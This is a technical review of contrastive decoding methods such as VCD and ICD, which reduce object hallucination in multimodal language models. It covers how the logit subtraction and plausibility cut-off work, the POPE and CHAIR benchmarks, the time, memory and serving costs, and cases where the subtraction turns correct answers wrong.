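# Costs and failure modes of decoding multimodal models against distorted inputs

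## How decoding against a distorted input works

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, video or audio as input and answers in text. A persistent fault in these models is object hallucination, which means naming an object that is not in the image. Developers can retrain a model on better data or use a separate program to correct its answers. Contrastive decoding instead runs the unchanged model twice for every token of the answer, with a clean pass on the original input and a distorted pass on a deliberately damaged copy. It then subtracts a share of the distorted scores from the clean ones. The reasoning is that a model given a damaged image relies mostly on learned word patterns, so a word that still scores well probably does so because of those patterns and not because of anything visible.

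### From picture and question to tokens

A language model computes with tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers, so a picture has to be converted into the same form. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the usual designs. Typically, a vision encoder extracts features from the picture, and a small learned interface converts them into vectors that the language model accepts. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research, the interface is a simple projection. InstructBLIP, which is also widely used, has a Q-Former, a small transformer that processes the question together with the picture and condenses the picture into a fixed number of tokens (32 in an example from *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* by Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2024). With either interface, the language model processes image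 tokens and question tokens as one sequence.

The model uses that sequence to give every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score for how well the token would continue the text. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until it produces an end marker.

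No step in this loop checks a word against the picture. Image tokens and words feed the same calculation, and the language model's predictions also reflect patterns learned from a body of text far larger than any collection of captioned images. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an early captioning system that described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. The paper compares this error with the predictions of two simpler models. The one given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the one given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

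Models also hallucinate objects that usually occur with the ones in the picture. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four models on MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Roughly half of the hallucinated objects came from the ten most common labels. In pictures with a dining table, more than half came from the ten objects that most often appear with one. Models also tend to answer yes, which Bai and colleagues attribute to instruction-following training data that contain few questions whose right answer is no.

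### A subtraction borrowed from text models

The remedy came from work on plain text. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) paired a large language model, the "expert", with a small one from the same family, the "amateur". They subtracted the amateur's log-probability for each token from the expert's and favoured the tokens with the largest difference. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so the subtraction removes much of this behaviour. In one example, the expert gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the subtraction still ranked it above the repetitive alternatives. One expert had 13 billion parameters and its amateur 125 million, so the extra model added very little running time.

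A model can be weak because it lacks part of its input, not only because it is small. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes context-aware decoding, a text method that contrasts a model's predictions with and without a supporting document to bring out the tokens that depend on the document. The multimodal version is nearly the same, with an image in place of the document.

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, made that move. The amateur in their method, VCD, is the same model at full size with a worse picture. For every token in the vocabulary they compute:

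final logit = (1 + alpha) × clean logit − alpha × distorted logit

Alpha is the contrast strength, the number that sets how much of the distorted pass to subtract. At alpha = 0 ordinary decoding returns; Leng and colleagues use alpha = 1. The same rule, rearranged, is easier to think with:

final logit = clean logit + alpha × (clean logit − distorted logit)

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call the difference in brackets the "contrastive adjustment". It is large and positive for a token whose score drops sharply when the picture is distorted, and close to zero for a token whose score stays the same.

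Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and the caption so far runs "The picture shows a". The word "dog" leads, but "frisbee" follows closely although there is no frisbee, because dogs on lawns so often come with one. With alpha = 1 the numbers might be these:

| Token | Clean logit | Distorted logit | Contrastive adjustment | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (present) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
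| frisbee (absent) | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The subtraction increases the lead of "dog" over "frisbee" from 0.4 to 2.2. If sampling were limited to these two tokens, the probability of "frisbee" would fall from about 40% to about 10%. Greedy decoding would have chosen "dog" anyway, because the subtraction changes its choice only when a different token becomes the highest-scoring one. The lead grows because the distortion lowered the score of "dog" by 2.0 points and that of "frisbee" by only 0.2. If it had lowered both equally, the lead would have stayed at 0.4 for any alpha.

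### One decoding step in VCD

VCD damages the picture with Gaussian noise, random values that it mixes into the image. The recipe comes from diffusion models, image generators that learn to draw by reversing exactly this kind of damage. Their forward process adds the noise in T small steps. At each step the new image is √(1 − gamma) times the previous one, plus noise of variance gamma, so the picture fades as the noise builds up. A program need not go through the steps one by one, because the sum of many Gaussian noises is again Gaussian noise. Bendre and colleagues give the shortcut, here with s for the share of the original that survives:

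distorted image = √s × original image + √(1 − s) × noise

Leng and colleagues set gamma to 0.1 and T to 999 for the POPE benchmark, described below, and to 500 for their other tests. These printed values seem inconsistent, because a constant gamma of 0.1 would leave less than a billionth of the picture's strength after 500 steps, so there would be no point in distinguishing 500 from 999. Presumably the noise per step varies in practice, which makes the released code a safer source for the schedule when reproducing the method.

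The program keeps two inputs, one with the original picture and one with the noisy copy. Both contain the same question and the answer so far. The model runs on each input and returns a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The program combines the two sets of logits by the rule above, removes tokens that fail a plausibility test on their clean probabilities, converts the remaining scores into probabilities and samples one token. It adds that token to both inputs and repeats the process. The distorted pass therefore always continues the text produced by the contrast, not an answer of its own.

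The method assumes that noise strengthens the errors the subtraction is meant to remove, and Leng and colleagues offer some evidence for this. As they gradually added noise to an image of a black banana among other fruit, "black" became less probable, while "yellow" and "green", the colours bananas usually have in text, became more probable. On MSCOCO photographs, distortion also made models more prone to hallucinate common objects and objects that often appear with a dining table. These tests show that habitual errors increase under noise. But the subtraction also needs noise to lower the right object's score more than the wrong object's on a given question, and the tests leave open whether it does.

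### One decoding step in ICD

Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) distorts the prompt instead of the image. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, add a misleading role to the instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector". With InstructBLIP, they feed this prefix to the Q-Former, which uses the instruction to select image features, so a misleading instruction leads to poorly chosen image tokens. In their example, an image of a dog, the run with the misleading prefix favours "person" and "fork", and subtracting its scores brings "dog" back to the top. As in VCD, each step runs the model twice on the same partial answer, subtracts one set of scores from the other, applies a plausibility test, and adds the same new token to both runs.

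LLaVA-1.5 has no Q-Former, so the prefix has to go to the language model itself, and Wang and colleagues saw a smaller gain there. They also found that a flattering prefix, which cast the model as a detector able to recognise every object, raised the hallucination rate, though less than the confused role did. Some of the damage seems to come from the presence of foreign text, regardless of its meaning.

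Their formula differs from VCD's, so values of lambda and alpha can't be compared directly. They use the clean logit minus lambda times the distorted logit, with lambda = 1. This is the VCD rule with lambda = alpha / (1 + alpha), apart from an overall scale that affects sampling but not greedy decoding. An alpha of 1 therefore corresponds to a lambda of 0.5. A lambda of 1 corresponds to no finite alpha, because it leaves only the contrastive adjustment, the clean logit minus the distorted one. With that setting, "dog" and "frisbee" in the example would score 2.0 and 0.2. Bendre and colleagues put both methods into the (1 + alpha) form.

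Two further methods leave the image and prompt unchanged and weaken the run inside the model. SID, from *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), keeps only the least attended image tokens after the first layers of the language model. AvisC, from Woo and colleagues, keeps the image tokens that draw unusually high attention and blanks the rest. Both then apply the same subtraction. Both papers report gains even though the methods keep opposite parts of the image, so it is unclear exactly what the weakened run has to get wrong for the subtraction to help.

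### The plausibility cut-off

Subtraction alone can rank an implausible token first. Suppose the dog example also included the token "carburettor", with a clean logit of 0.5 and a distorted logit of −7.0. Neither pass makes it a likely choice, but its score is 2 × 0.5 + 7.0 = 8.0, one point above "dog". Li and colleagues found a real case in their work on text. The large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, and the small model gave it a far smaller one. The ratio between the two gave the token the highest contrast of all.

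Their solution, which VCD and ICD both adopt, is to drop every token that the clean pass makes too improbable. A token y stays in the running only if

p_clean(y) ≥ beta × max p_clean

where max p_clean is the probability of the likeliest token in the clean pass. All other tokens get a final probability of zero. Beta lies between 0 and 1, and Leng and colleagues set it to 0.1, so a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the leader. In logits this allows a gap of about 2.3 points. With "dog" at 5.0 the line runs at 2.7: "frisbee" stays and "carburettor" goes. The distorted pass plays no part in the test.

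The cut-off also protects easy choices. After the fragment "unic", both text models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability close to 0.99. Pure subtraction would leave that ending with a score of almost zero, and worse endings would overtake it. VCD is less prone to this error because it adds the adjustment to the clean logit, and the cut-off removes the remaining risk. At beta = 0.1, no other token can pass the cut-off when the leading token has a clean probability above 10/11 (about 91 per cent), so the contrast cannot change the outcome.

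Papers call this rule the adaptive plausibility constraint. Li et al. (2022) and the ICD paper (Wang et al.) write alpha for the number that VCD calls beta.

### POPE and CHAIR

Two measures of object hallucination recur throughout this literature. Li, Du and colleagues designed POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, as a set of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". The standard version has 500 images with six questions each. Half of the questions concern objects that are present, and the absent objects come from three kinds of selection:

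- The random set takes any object that is missing from the image.
- The popular set takes the missing objects that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- The adversarial set takes the missing objects that most often accompany what the image does show.

For a picture of a laid table, the random set might ask about a giraffe and the adversarial set about a fork, so the adversarial questions are the most likely to trigger the habits that cause hallucination. Because half the correct answers are yes and half are no, a model that always answers yes scores 50 per cent. Some early models did barely better. mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 96 per cent of the random questions and reached 53.3 per cent accuracy. Papers therefore also report precision, the share of yes answers that are right, recall, the share of present objects that get a yes, and F1, which combines the two.

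Leng and colleagues ran POPE on three image collections, with 27,000 questions in total. On the MSCOCO questions, with sampling, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3 to 87.7 per cent on the random set and from 79.0 to 80.9 per cent on the adversarial set. Bendre and colleagues attribute such gains to a change in decoding behaviour rather than to the suppression of hallucinations.

*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses POPE, with the same 500 images and six questions, but adds a request to answer yes or no. Woo and colleagues avoided instructions to answer in one word because they found that this constraint noticeably changes performance. POPE scores from two papers may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the decoding method.

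CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, measures free captions. It compares the objects in a caption with the objects in the image's labels and reference captions, and it comes in two forms:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Lower is better for both CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s. One of the paper's examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph without a bench. One of the three objects in the caption is wrong, so CHAIR_i is 0.33, and for this single caption CHAIR_s is 1. A list of synonyms maps words such as "player" to the label "person". The standard version covers only the 80 MSCOCO objects, so it doesn't count invented objects of any other kind.

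CHAIR scores also depend heavily on how much a model writes. In the study that introduced POPE, Li and colleagues gave the original LLaVA model two nearly synonymous prompts. When they asked for a short caption, the captions averaged 64 words and 32.7 per cent contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for a brief description, the average length rose to 91 words and the share to 62.7 per cent. A decoding method can lower its CHAIR score by shortening captions, so the score means little without the caption length.

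### The complaints of 2024

Leng and colleagues presented VCD as a method with minimal computational overhead compared with fine-tuning on special datasets, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and using a separately trained model to revise finished answers. That claim is fair, because VCD needs no training run, new data or second model in memory, and a developer can switch it on for an existing model the same day. But the comparison does not include ordinary decoding with the same model, which needs one pass per token where VCD needs two.

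Wang and colleagues criticized VCD early on, when they proposed ICD. They objected that VCD is sensitive to its settings and needs extra processing to distort images "via diffusion models". They overstate the processing, because VCD borrows only the noise formula from diffusion models, and applying it takes one weighted sum per pixel. Most of the added computation comes from the second pass through the model, which ICD also needs.

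Huo and colleagues then set out, as grounds for SID, the three complaints that have followed these methods since:

1. The second pass doubles the cost of producing an answer.
2. Each task needs its own carefully designed distortion. For ICD-style methods they cite one negative prompt that casts the model as a confused object detector and another that tells it to answer with the opposite of what the user asks.
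3. The distorted pass adds what they call uncertainty noise: it changes the final scores without regard to whether the input supports a token.

The doubled computation follows almost directly from the procedure, at least for VCD and ICD as first published. Uncertainty noise is harder to establish, and Huo and colleagues argue for it by removing the plausibility cut-off. With sampling, LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.9 per cent on POPE's random questions under ordinary decoding and 83.3 under VCD without the cut-off. On the adversarial questions, it scored 78.7 and 76.2. If the subtraction mainly removed hallucinations, it should have helped on its own, above all on the adversarial set. The experiment suggests that a good part of the benefit under sampling depends on the cut-off, which uses nothing from the distorted pass. It does not count against the complete method, because Leng and colleagues never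 recommended VCD without the cut-off.

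## What the second pass costs in time, memory and serving capacity

Adding a distorted pass roughly doubles the time an answer takes. In published timings for one user asking about one picture, VCD and ICD take 1.7 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary decoding. A single answer needs only 5 to 12 per cent more memory, but on a busy server that increase can halve the number of people the machine serves at once. The usual overhead tables leave this out.

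### Two stages, each run twice

A multimodal model answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the picture and the question in a single pass. LLaVA-1.5 turns every picture into 576 tokens, so with the question and a system prompt it processes a little over 600 tokens in this stage. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time.

Reading and decoding load a GPU differently. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so reading 630 tokens takes some 9 trillion operations, which is on the order of a tenth of a second on the GPUs in these papers. Decoding one new token takes only 14 billion operations, but the GPU has to fetch every parameter from memory, and at two bytes each the parameters come to 14 GB. An RTX 3090 can fetch about 0.94 TB per second, so each new token takes at least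 about 15 milliseconds. Most of the time therefore goes to reading when the answer is one word, and to decoding when it is a long caption.

VCD repeats both stages in full, including running the vision encoder on the image. ICD could save a little of the first stage by running the vision encoder once for both passes, since the image stays the same. Every component that processes the misleading prefix, including InstructBLIP's Q-Former, still has to run again.

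Decoding would be far slower without the key-value cache. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. It compares each later token with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much attention to give each one, then combines their values accordingly. Adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier keys and values, so the program stores them and processes only the newest token at each step.

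The distorted pass cannot reuse the clean pass's cache, even though both contain the same question and partial answer. The word "dog" has the same key in both passes at the first layer. By the second layer, its representation includes information from the image tokens, which differ between passes, so its keys and values differ from there on. Only tokens before the image, such as the system prompt, have identical entries at every layer. Each branch (one pass carried through the whole answer) therefore keeps its own cache.

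### Timings on single pictures

Several groups have timed VCD on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. *ONLY* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) report timings for captions of at most 128 tokens. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, 2026) reports the time per token. Huo and colleagues timed both VCD and ICD on the whole adversarial set of POPE.

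| Source | GPU | Task | Ordinary decoding | With a distorted pass | Ratio | Extra peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | RTX 6000 Ada | One caption | 3.47 s | VCD: 6.97 s | 2.01 | 804 MB (5%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | A40 | One caption | 3.1 s | VCD: 6.5 s | 2.10 | 1,780 MB (12%) |
| Wu, Zhang and Song | RTX 3090 | One token | 29.65 ms | VCD: 56.04 ms | 1.89 | not reported |
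| Huo and colleagues | V100 | POPE set | 494 s | VCD: 904 s | 1.83 | 1,080 MB (7%) |
| Huo and colleagues | V100 | POPE set | 494 s | ICD: 974 s | 1.97 | 1,170 MB (7%) |

All these figures come from people proposing a rival method, who had no particular reason to tune VCD for speed. Still, the ratio is consistent enough across four GPUs to trust. The absolute times are a weaker guide to other setups. An A40 reads from memory more slowly than an RTX 6000 Ada, yet it finished its captions sooner, so the software or caption length must have differed.

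POPE answers are so short that nearly all the time goes to reading the input. If Huo and colleagues used the standard 3,000 questions, each took about 0.16 seconds with ordinary decoding and 0.30 with VCD. VCD therefore nearly doubles the time for reading the input as well as for decoding. The ratio on POPE is somewhat below 2, presumably because steps such as loading the image from disk happen only once.

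Shortening the distorted input saves almost no time on long answers. Two related methods, M3ID and PAI, contrast the ordinary run with one that has no picture, which removes 576 tokens. Wan and colleagues still measured 7.05 seconds per caption for M3ID, and Wu, Zhang and Song measured 56.35 milliseconds per token for PAI, both slightly more than for VCD. The GPU reads the same 14 GB of parameters at every step, whether the cache holds 760 tokens or 180.

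A method can also be much slower than its number of forward passes suggests. Wu, Zhang and Song class CODE, like VCD, as a method with two forward passes, but it took 113.05 milliseconds per token in the same test, 3.8 times as long as ordinary decoding. CODE contrasts the picture with a description that the model has written itself, and writing that description first presumably accounts for the discrepancy.

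### Running the branches in turn or as one batch

A ratio near 2 is to be expected if the program finishes the clean pass before starting the distorted one, because it then fetches all the parameters twice. The program can instead stack both inputs in a batch of two, so that the GPU fetches each parameter once and applies it to both. Decoding spends most of its time fetching parameters, so the second branch should then add little time. When reading the input, the GPU is already busy with arithmetic for hundreds of tokens, so batching saves much less. Batching should therefore help more with captions, which take more decoding steps, than with yes-or-no questions.

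Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Introspection*, tried both arrangements with a more elaborate method, VLI. It first looks for a suspicious word and the part of the picture that the word depends on. It then runs the model on the original picture, on a version that keeps only that part, and on a version that keeps everything else. Ordinary decoding took 44.71 milliseconds per token. VLI took 216.22 milliseconds when it ran the three versions one after another and 95.41 when it ran them in one batch, which was 2.27 times as fast.

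When its passes ran one after another, VLI took 4.84 times as long as ordinary decoding, which is more than three passes would explain. Some of the excess probably arises because VLI also needs a run without the picture to detect suspicious words and an image-editing model to fill in the parts it removes. Running the passes as a batch reduced the time to 2.13 times that of ordinary decoding, although by the argument about fetching, the extra branches should have added almost no time. The same additional steps may account for some of the remaining overhead.

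The same table lists VCD at 76.28 milliseconds per token, which is 1.71 times the ordinary time and the lowest ratio in any of these tests. Liu and colleagues describe batching only for their own method, so it is unclear whether VCD was also batched. For a single user, a well-batched VCD should be faster than this on long answers, but that would need to be measured.

### Why video overheads look smaller

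The slowdown is much smaller on video. In *SEASON*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter video models on VidHalluc, a benchmark of questions about video clips, with eight frames per clip and an H100 GPU. LLaVA-OV-7B took 0.80 seconds per yes-or-no question with ordinary decoding. It took 0.94 seconds, about 17 per cent more, with TCD, which contrasts the clip with a copy that lacks some of the frames. Across both models and all four kinds of task, TCD added 11 to 19 per cent. The SEASON method uses two distorted versions of the clip and so has three branches. It took 1.21 seconds per yes-or-no question and added 41 to 55 per cent across the same models and tasks.

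The paper doesn't explain TCD's low overhead, but one possible reason is the shorter input. TCD keeps every second or every fourth frame, so its distorted branch reads four frames or two, while both of SEASON's distorted branches read all eight. SEASON's two branches together added 0.41 seconds, about 0.2 each, and TCD's single branch added 0.14, so dropping frames does seem to save time. But even a full-length branch added only a quarter of the ordinary decoding time, whereas VCD on a still picture nearly doubles it.

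Short answers can't be the whole explanation either, because POPE answers are just as short and VCD added 83 per cent there. Another possible explanation is work done once per clip, however many branches follow, such as unpacking the video file and preparing the frames. On a GPU as fast as an H100, this work may well take longer than running the model. Batching the branches would have a similar effect, and total times alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

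If this is right, the 17 per cent overhead is a poor guide to video in general. With hundreds of frames, or answers several paragraphs long, the model takes up a larger share of the total time, so the overhead should be larger too.

Counting passes can also miss most of the added computation. In *MACD*, Xiao and Zhou (2026) describe their video method as adding only one forward pass per step, which is correct for decoding. Before the first token, however, an object detector processes every frame, and the program then tunes the distortion over several rounds. Each round runs the model on the masked clip and backpropagates through all its layers to find which masks to strengthen. Backpropagation also raises peak memory, because it needs intermediate results that ordinary inference discards at once. Even a one-word answer requires all of this preparation, and a second question about the same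 clip requires it again because the tuning depends on the question as well as the clip.

### Memory for one user and for a full server

The size of the cache follows from the design of the model. The language model in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers. For every token, each layer stores one key and one value of 4,096 numbers each, and each number takes two bytes:

32 layers × 2 × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB per token

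A captioning request with 576 image tokens, about 55 tokens of instructions and question, and a 128-token answer comes to about 760 tokens. Its cache takes about 0.4 GB. Both branches share the parameters, which take 14 GB, so for one user a second cache adds only about 3 per cent to total memory.

The measured increases for VCD are larger, from 0.8 to 1.8 GB, so something besides the cache must be growing. The extra is most likely the temporary results of the second run and memory that the software reserves in advance. Wan and colleagues also measured 0.63 GB of extra memory for M3ID, whose second cache should take less than 0.1 GB because it holds no picture.

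Liu and colleagues give very different figures, about 2 times the ordinary memory for VCD and about 3 times for VLI when its branches run in a batch. They estimated these from the number of parallel branches rather than measuring them. The estimates are sound for the caches but far too high for total memory with one user, because a second branch does not need a second copy of the parameters. They also give exactly the ordinary memory for VLI when its branches run one after another. That looks too low, because the program must still keep all the branches' caches between steps or spend time rebuilding them.

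On a server with many users, by contrast, the caches can take up more memory than the parameters. For example, a GPU with 80 GB of memory has 60 GB left for caches if the parameters take 14 GB and 6 GB is reserved for temporary results. That is enough for about 150 captioning requests at 0.4 GB each. VCD needs two caches per request, so the same GPU can hold only about 75 requests. These request counts are calculated, not measured.

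| Second branch | Cached tokens per request | Cache per request | Requests in 60 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 760 | 0.40 GB | about 150 |
| Without the picture | 944 | 0.49 GB | about 120 |
| Full length, as in VCD | 1,520 | 0.80 GB | about 75 |

On a full server, leaving the picture out of the second pass saves a good deal of capacity, although it saved no time for a single user. Running the two passes as a batch of two loses most of its advantage, because other people's requests already use the processing capacity that a single user leaves idle while the GPU fetches parameters. If 150 branches fit into memory, the server can handle 150 users with ordinary decoding or 75 with VCD, so each step produces half as many useful tokens with VCD.

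The same reasoning applies to newer models, but many of them have a smaller cache because groups of attention heads share keys and values. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models in the SEASON tests, has 28 layers and stores 512 numbers per key or value, so a token takes about 0.06 MB, a ninth of the figure for LLaVA-1.5. A server running this model fills its memory much later, and may reach some other limit first, such as arithmetic. If a server rarely runs near its limits, the lost capacity doesn't matter, and its operator only has to weigh the longer wait.

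### What the serving software must allow

The program can't choose the next token until it has subtracted one set of logits from the other, so it needs both sets at every step. The method therefore can't work through a commercial interface that returns only text. Log-probabilities could replace the logits, because within one pass a log-probability is the logit minus a constant, and that constant cancels when the program turns scores into probabilities. But some interfaces return log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, and a token that passes the plausibility cut-off in the clean pass may be missing from the distorted pass's list. The caller would also have to send two requests for every token and make the model continue a partial answer each time.

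That leaves models that operators run on their own hardware. VCD and ICD need only the logits, but some of their successors need more access to the model. VLI changes the internal state of every layer, and MACD needs gradients, which serving software normally does not compute.

Even with full access, serving software complicates contrastive decoding because it treats each request as independent, starting, pausing and ending requests one by one to keep the GPU busy. The two branches of a contrast have to stay at the same position in the same text, so the software must start them together and give both the same new token. With sampling, it must make one random draw for the pair, since two separate draws from the same probabilities can produce different words. If memory runs short and the software pauses one branch, the other has to wait, and when the answer ends the software must free both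 caches.

vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, offers a partial way in. Since 2025 it has accepted custom code that can edit the logits of all running requests at each step, before the program picks the tokens. Such code could look up the two branches of a pair, combine their scores and write the result back to both. Under greedy decoding they would then pick the same token. But this interface changes scores and has no say over scheduling, so keeping both branches in the same step remains the operator's problem. vLLM also changes quickly, and anyone planning a deployment should check whether the current release can pair requests before building this by hand.

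The alternative is to call the model twice in an ordinary research script. This works and takes little code, but it gives up the scheduling that lets a server handle many users efficiently. On a busy machine, losing that scheduling can reduce throughput more than the second pass itself does.

### Reporting the cost fairly

The measured slowdown depends on whether time is compared per token or per answer. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, ordinary decoding produced 70 tokens in 3.13 seconds, and VCD produced 81 tokens in 6.18 seconds. VCD therefore took 1.71 times as long per token and 1.97 times as long per answer. Time per answer matters to users, and time per token matters to engineers comparing methods, so a paper should report both, along with the length of the answers. It should also report the time to the first token separately, because batching shortens decoding much more than reading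 the input.

Authors should also state how they ran the branches, on which GPU and with how many requests at once. Almost all the figures above describe one request on an otherwise idle machine. For a service, it is more useful to know how many answers per minute the machine completes at full load, with and without the method. The total should also include detectors, image editors and tuning rounds, even when they run before decoding begins.

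Readers need a hallucination or accuracy score beside each timing to see whether the extra pass helped, and both should come from the same run. Zhu and colleagues list a CHAIR_s of 20.4 for ordinary decoding and 20.3 for VCD, almost no improvement, next to timings for captions of up to 128 tokens. Their paper gives the same two scores for captions of at most 64 tokens, so the timings and scores seem to come from different captions. Wan and colleagues measured both at 128 tokens, where VCD took twice as long and lowered CHAIR_s only from 55.0 to 54.4. In the efficiency table of Huo and colleagues, VCD was slightly less accurate than ordinary decoding, at 78.1 against 79.1 per cent, while ICD reached 80.2.

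Ordinary decoding with the same model is a weak baseline for VCD, which uses twice the computation. A 13-billion-parameter model needs nearly twice as many operations per token as a 7-billion-parameter one, so where memory allows, a fairer test would compare the smaller model using VCD with the larger model using ordinary decoding.

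## How the subtraction can turn correct answers into wrong ones

The second pass takes extra time, and the subtraction can also replace a correct answer from ordinary decoding with a wrong one. In a controlled test with 2,000 questions, described below, VCD corrected 62 wrong answers and made 100 correct ones wrong.

### The condition for success

Suppose a present object and an absent one compete for the next token. Call the present object's logit minus the absent object's logit its lead. Contrastive decoding adds alpha times the contrastive adjustment to each clean logit, so the lead becomes

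final lead = clean lead + alpha × (adjustment of the present object − adjustment of the absent object)

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *CONCOR* that the method helps only if the distortion lowers the present object's logit by more than the absent object's. If the absent object's logit falls further, the subtraction shrinks the present object's lead, and the wrong word scores higher once that reduction exceeds the lead on the clean input.

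*MAD* (2026), which proposes a related decoding method, describes a larger drop for the present object as the normal case, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. Take the dog on the lawn again, with alpha = 1 and the same clean logits as before, but with different effects of the noise:

| Token | Clean logit | Distorted logit | Contrastive adjustment | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (present) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
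| frisbee (absent) | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would have chosen "dog", which led "frisbee" by 0.4. The subtraction reduces that lead by 0.5, so the caption mentions a frisbee instead. This could happen if the dog is large enough to remain recognisable through the noise, while part of the score for "frisbee" comes from a pale patch of grass that the noise hides. In that case the model has misread the picture, and the subtraction counts the misreading as visual evidence. The plausibility cut-off doesn't exclude "frisbee", because it is about two thirds as probable as "dog" in the clean pass and only needs to be a tenth as probable.

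With alpha = 1 the formula can also be written as

final lead = 2 × clean lead − distorted lead

In the example, the distorted pass puts "dog" ahead by 0.9, more than twice its clean lead, so the subtraction flips the answer. The distorted pass therefore does the most harm when it strongly favours the right word. The subtraction repairs a wrong answer only if the distortion more than doubles the wrong word's lead. If the distortion erases any preference between the two words, the subtraction doubles the clean lead and their order stays the same.

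On a POPE question, the competing tokens are "yes" and "no". The subtraction should move the scores away from "yes" when the object is absent and leave a correct "yes" alone when it is present. Bendre and colleagues measured how far the subtraction moved the scores on each question that a model had answered "yes". In a randomly drawn pair of one false "yes" and one true "yes", VCD pushes the false one further away from "yes" 52.3 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The figure was 63.9 per cent for ICD and 69.1 per cent for SID.

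Even SID, despite its better separation, doesn't correct the false yeses. On average, it moved them 1.61 points further towards "yes" and the true ones 3.11 points. Bendre and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, and from the eighth layer onwards it could detect whether the object was present. The model therefore contains the information needed for a selective correction, but the contrastive adjustment hardly reflects it.

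### The case for uncertainty noise

Huo and colleagues attribute such failures to uncertainty noise, which arises because VCD and ICD distort the input without regard to the picture's content or the question. In their illustration, the noisy picture raises the scores of "football" and "basketball" and greatly lowers the score of "baseball". The subtraction then gives "baseball" a large boost, which helps only if "baseball" is the right word.

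Huo and colleagues' first evidence comes from greedy decoding with LLaVA-1.5 on the MSCOCO part of POPE. VCD lowered accuracy from 88.8 to 87.8 per cent on the random set, where the absent objects are easy to rule out, but raised it from 79.3 to 80.9 per cent on the adversarial set. They conclude that the subtraction removes some errors caused by objects that often occur together, but weakens correct answers where there was little to fix.

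They also tested the weakened runs on their own and found that a model still answers almost as well when given a noisy picture or a misleading instruction. The table compares these scores with the results of subtracting each kind of run. Ordinary greedy decoding scores 88.8 and 79.3.

| Weakened run | Alone: random | Alone: adversarial | After subtraction: random | After subtraction: adversarial |
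|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy picture (VCD) | 88.0 | 78.9 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | 88.2 | 79.1 | 87.9 | 80.2 |
| Most attended image tokens only | 85.6 | 77.1 | 87.0 | 76.5 |
| Least attended image tokens only (SID) | 55.3 | 54.0 | 89.3 | 83.3 |

The run with the least attended tokens is close to guessing, and it is the only one whose subtraction improves both scores. The other runs still score the right answer highest on most questions, so subtracting them often reduces that answer's lead. The effect depends on which answers a run gets wrong and by how much, so overall accuracy is only a rough guide to it. For example, the run with the most attended tokens is slightly less accurate than the noisy run, but subtracting it does more damage.

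The distortion harms captions more. With only the noisy picture as input, CHAIR_s rose from 49.6 to 56.7, so the noise does produce additional hallucinations for VCD to subtract. With ICD, however, models often refused to describe the picture when they got the misleading instruction, and the scores behind a refusal are poor evidence of which objects a model is prone to invent.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found the opposite pattern on POPE, also using greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 and MSCOCO pictures. VCD raised accuracy on the random set from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent and lowered it on the adversarial set from 83.6 to 81.9. They attribute both changes to a general shift towards answering yes. With the noisy picture alone, they measured an accuracy of 76.7 per cent on the random set, where Huo and colleagues measured 88.0. A different amount of noise could explain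 this gap. The conflicting results make it doubtful that VCD reliably helps with hard questions and harms easy ones. The only consistent finding is that it changes greedy accuracy by one or two points, in either direction.

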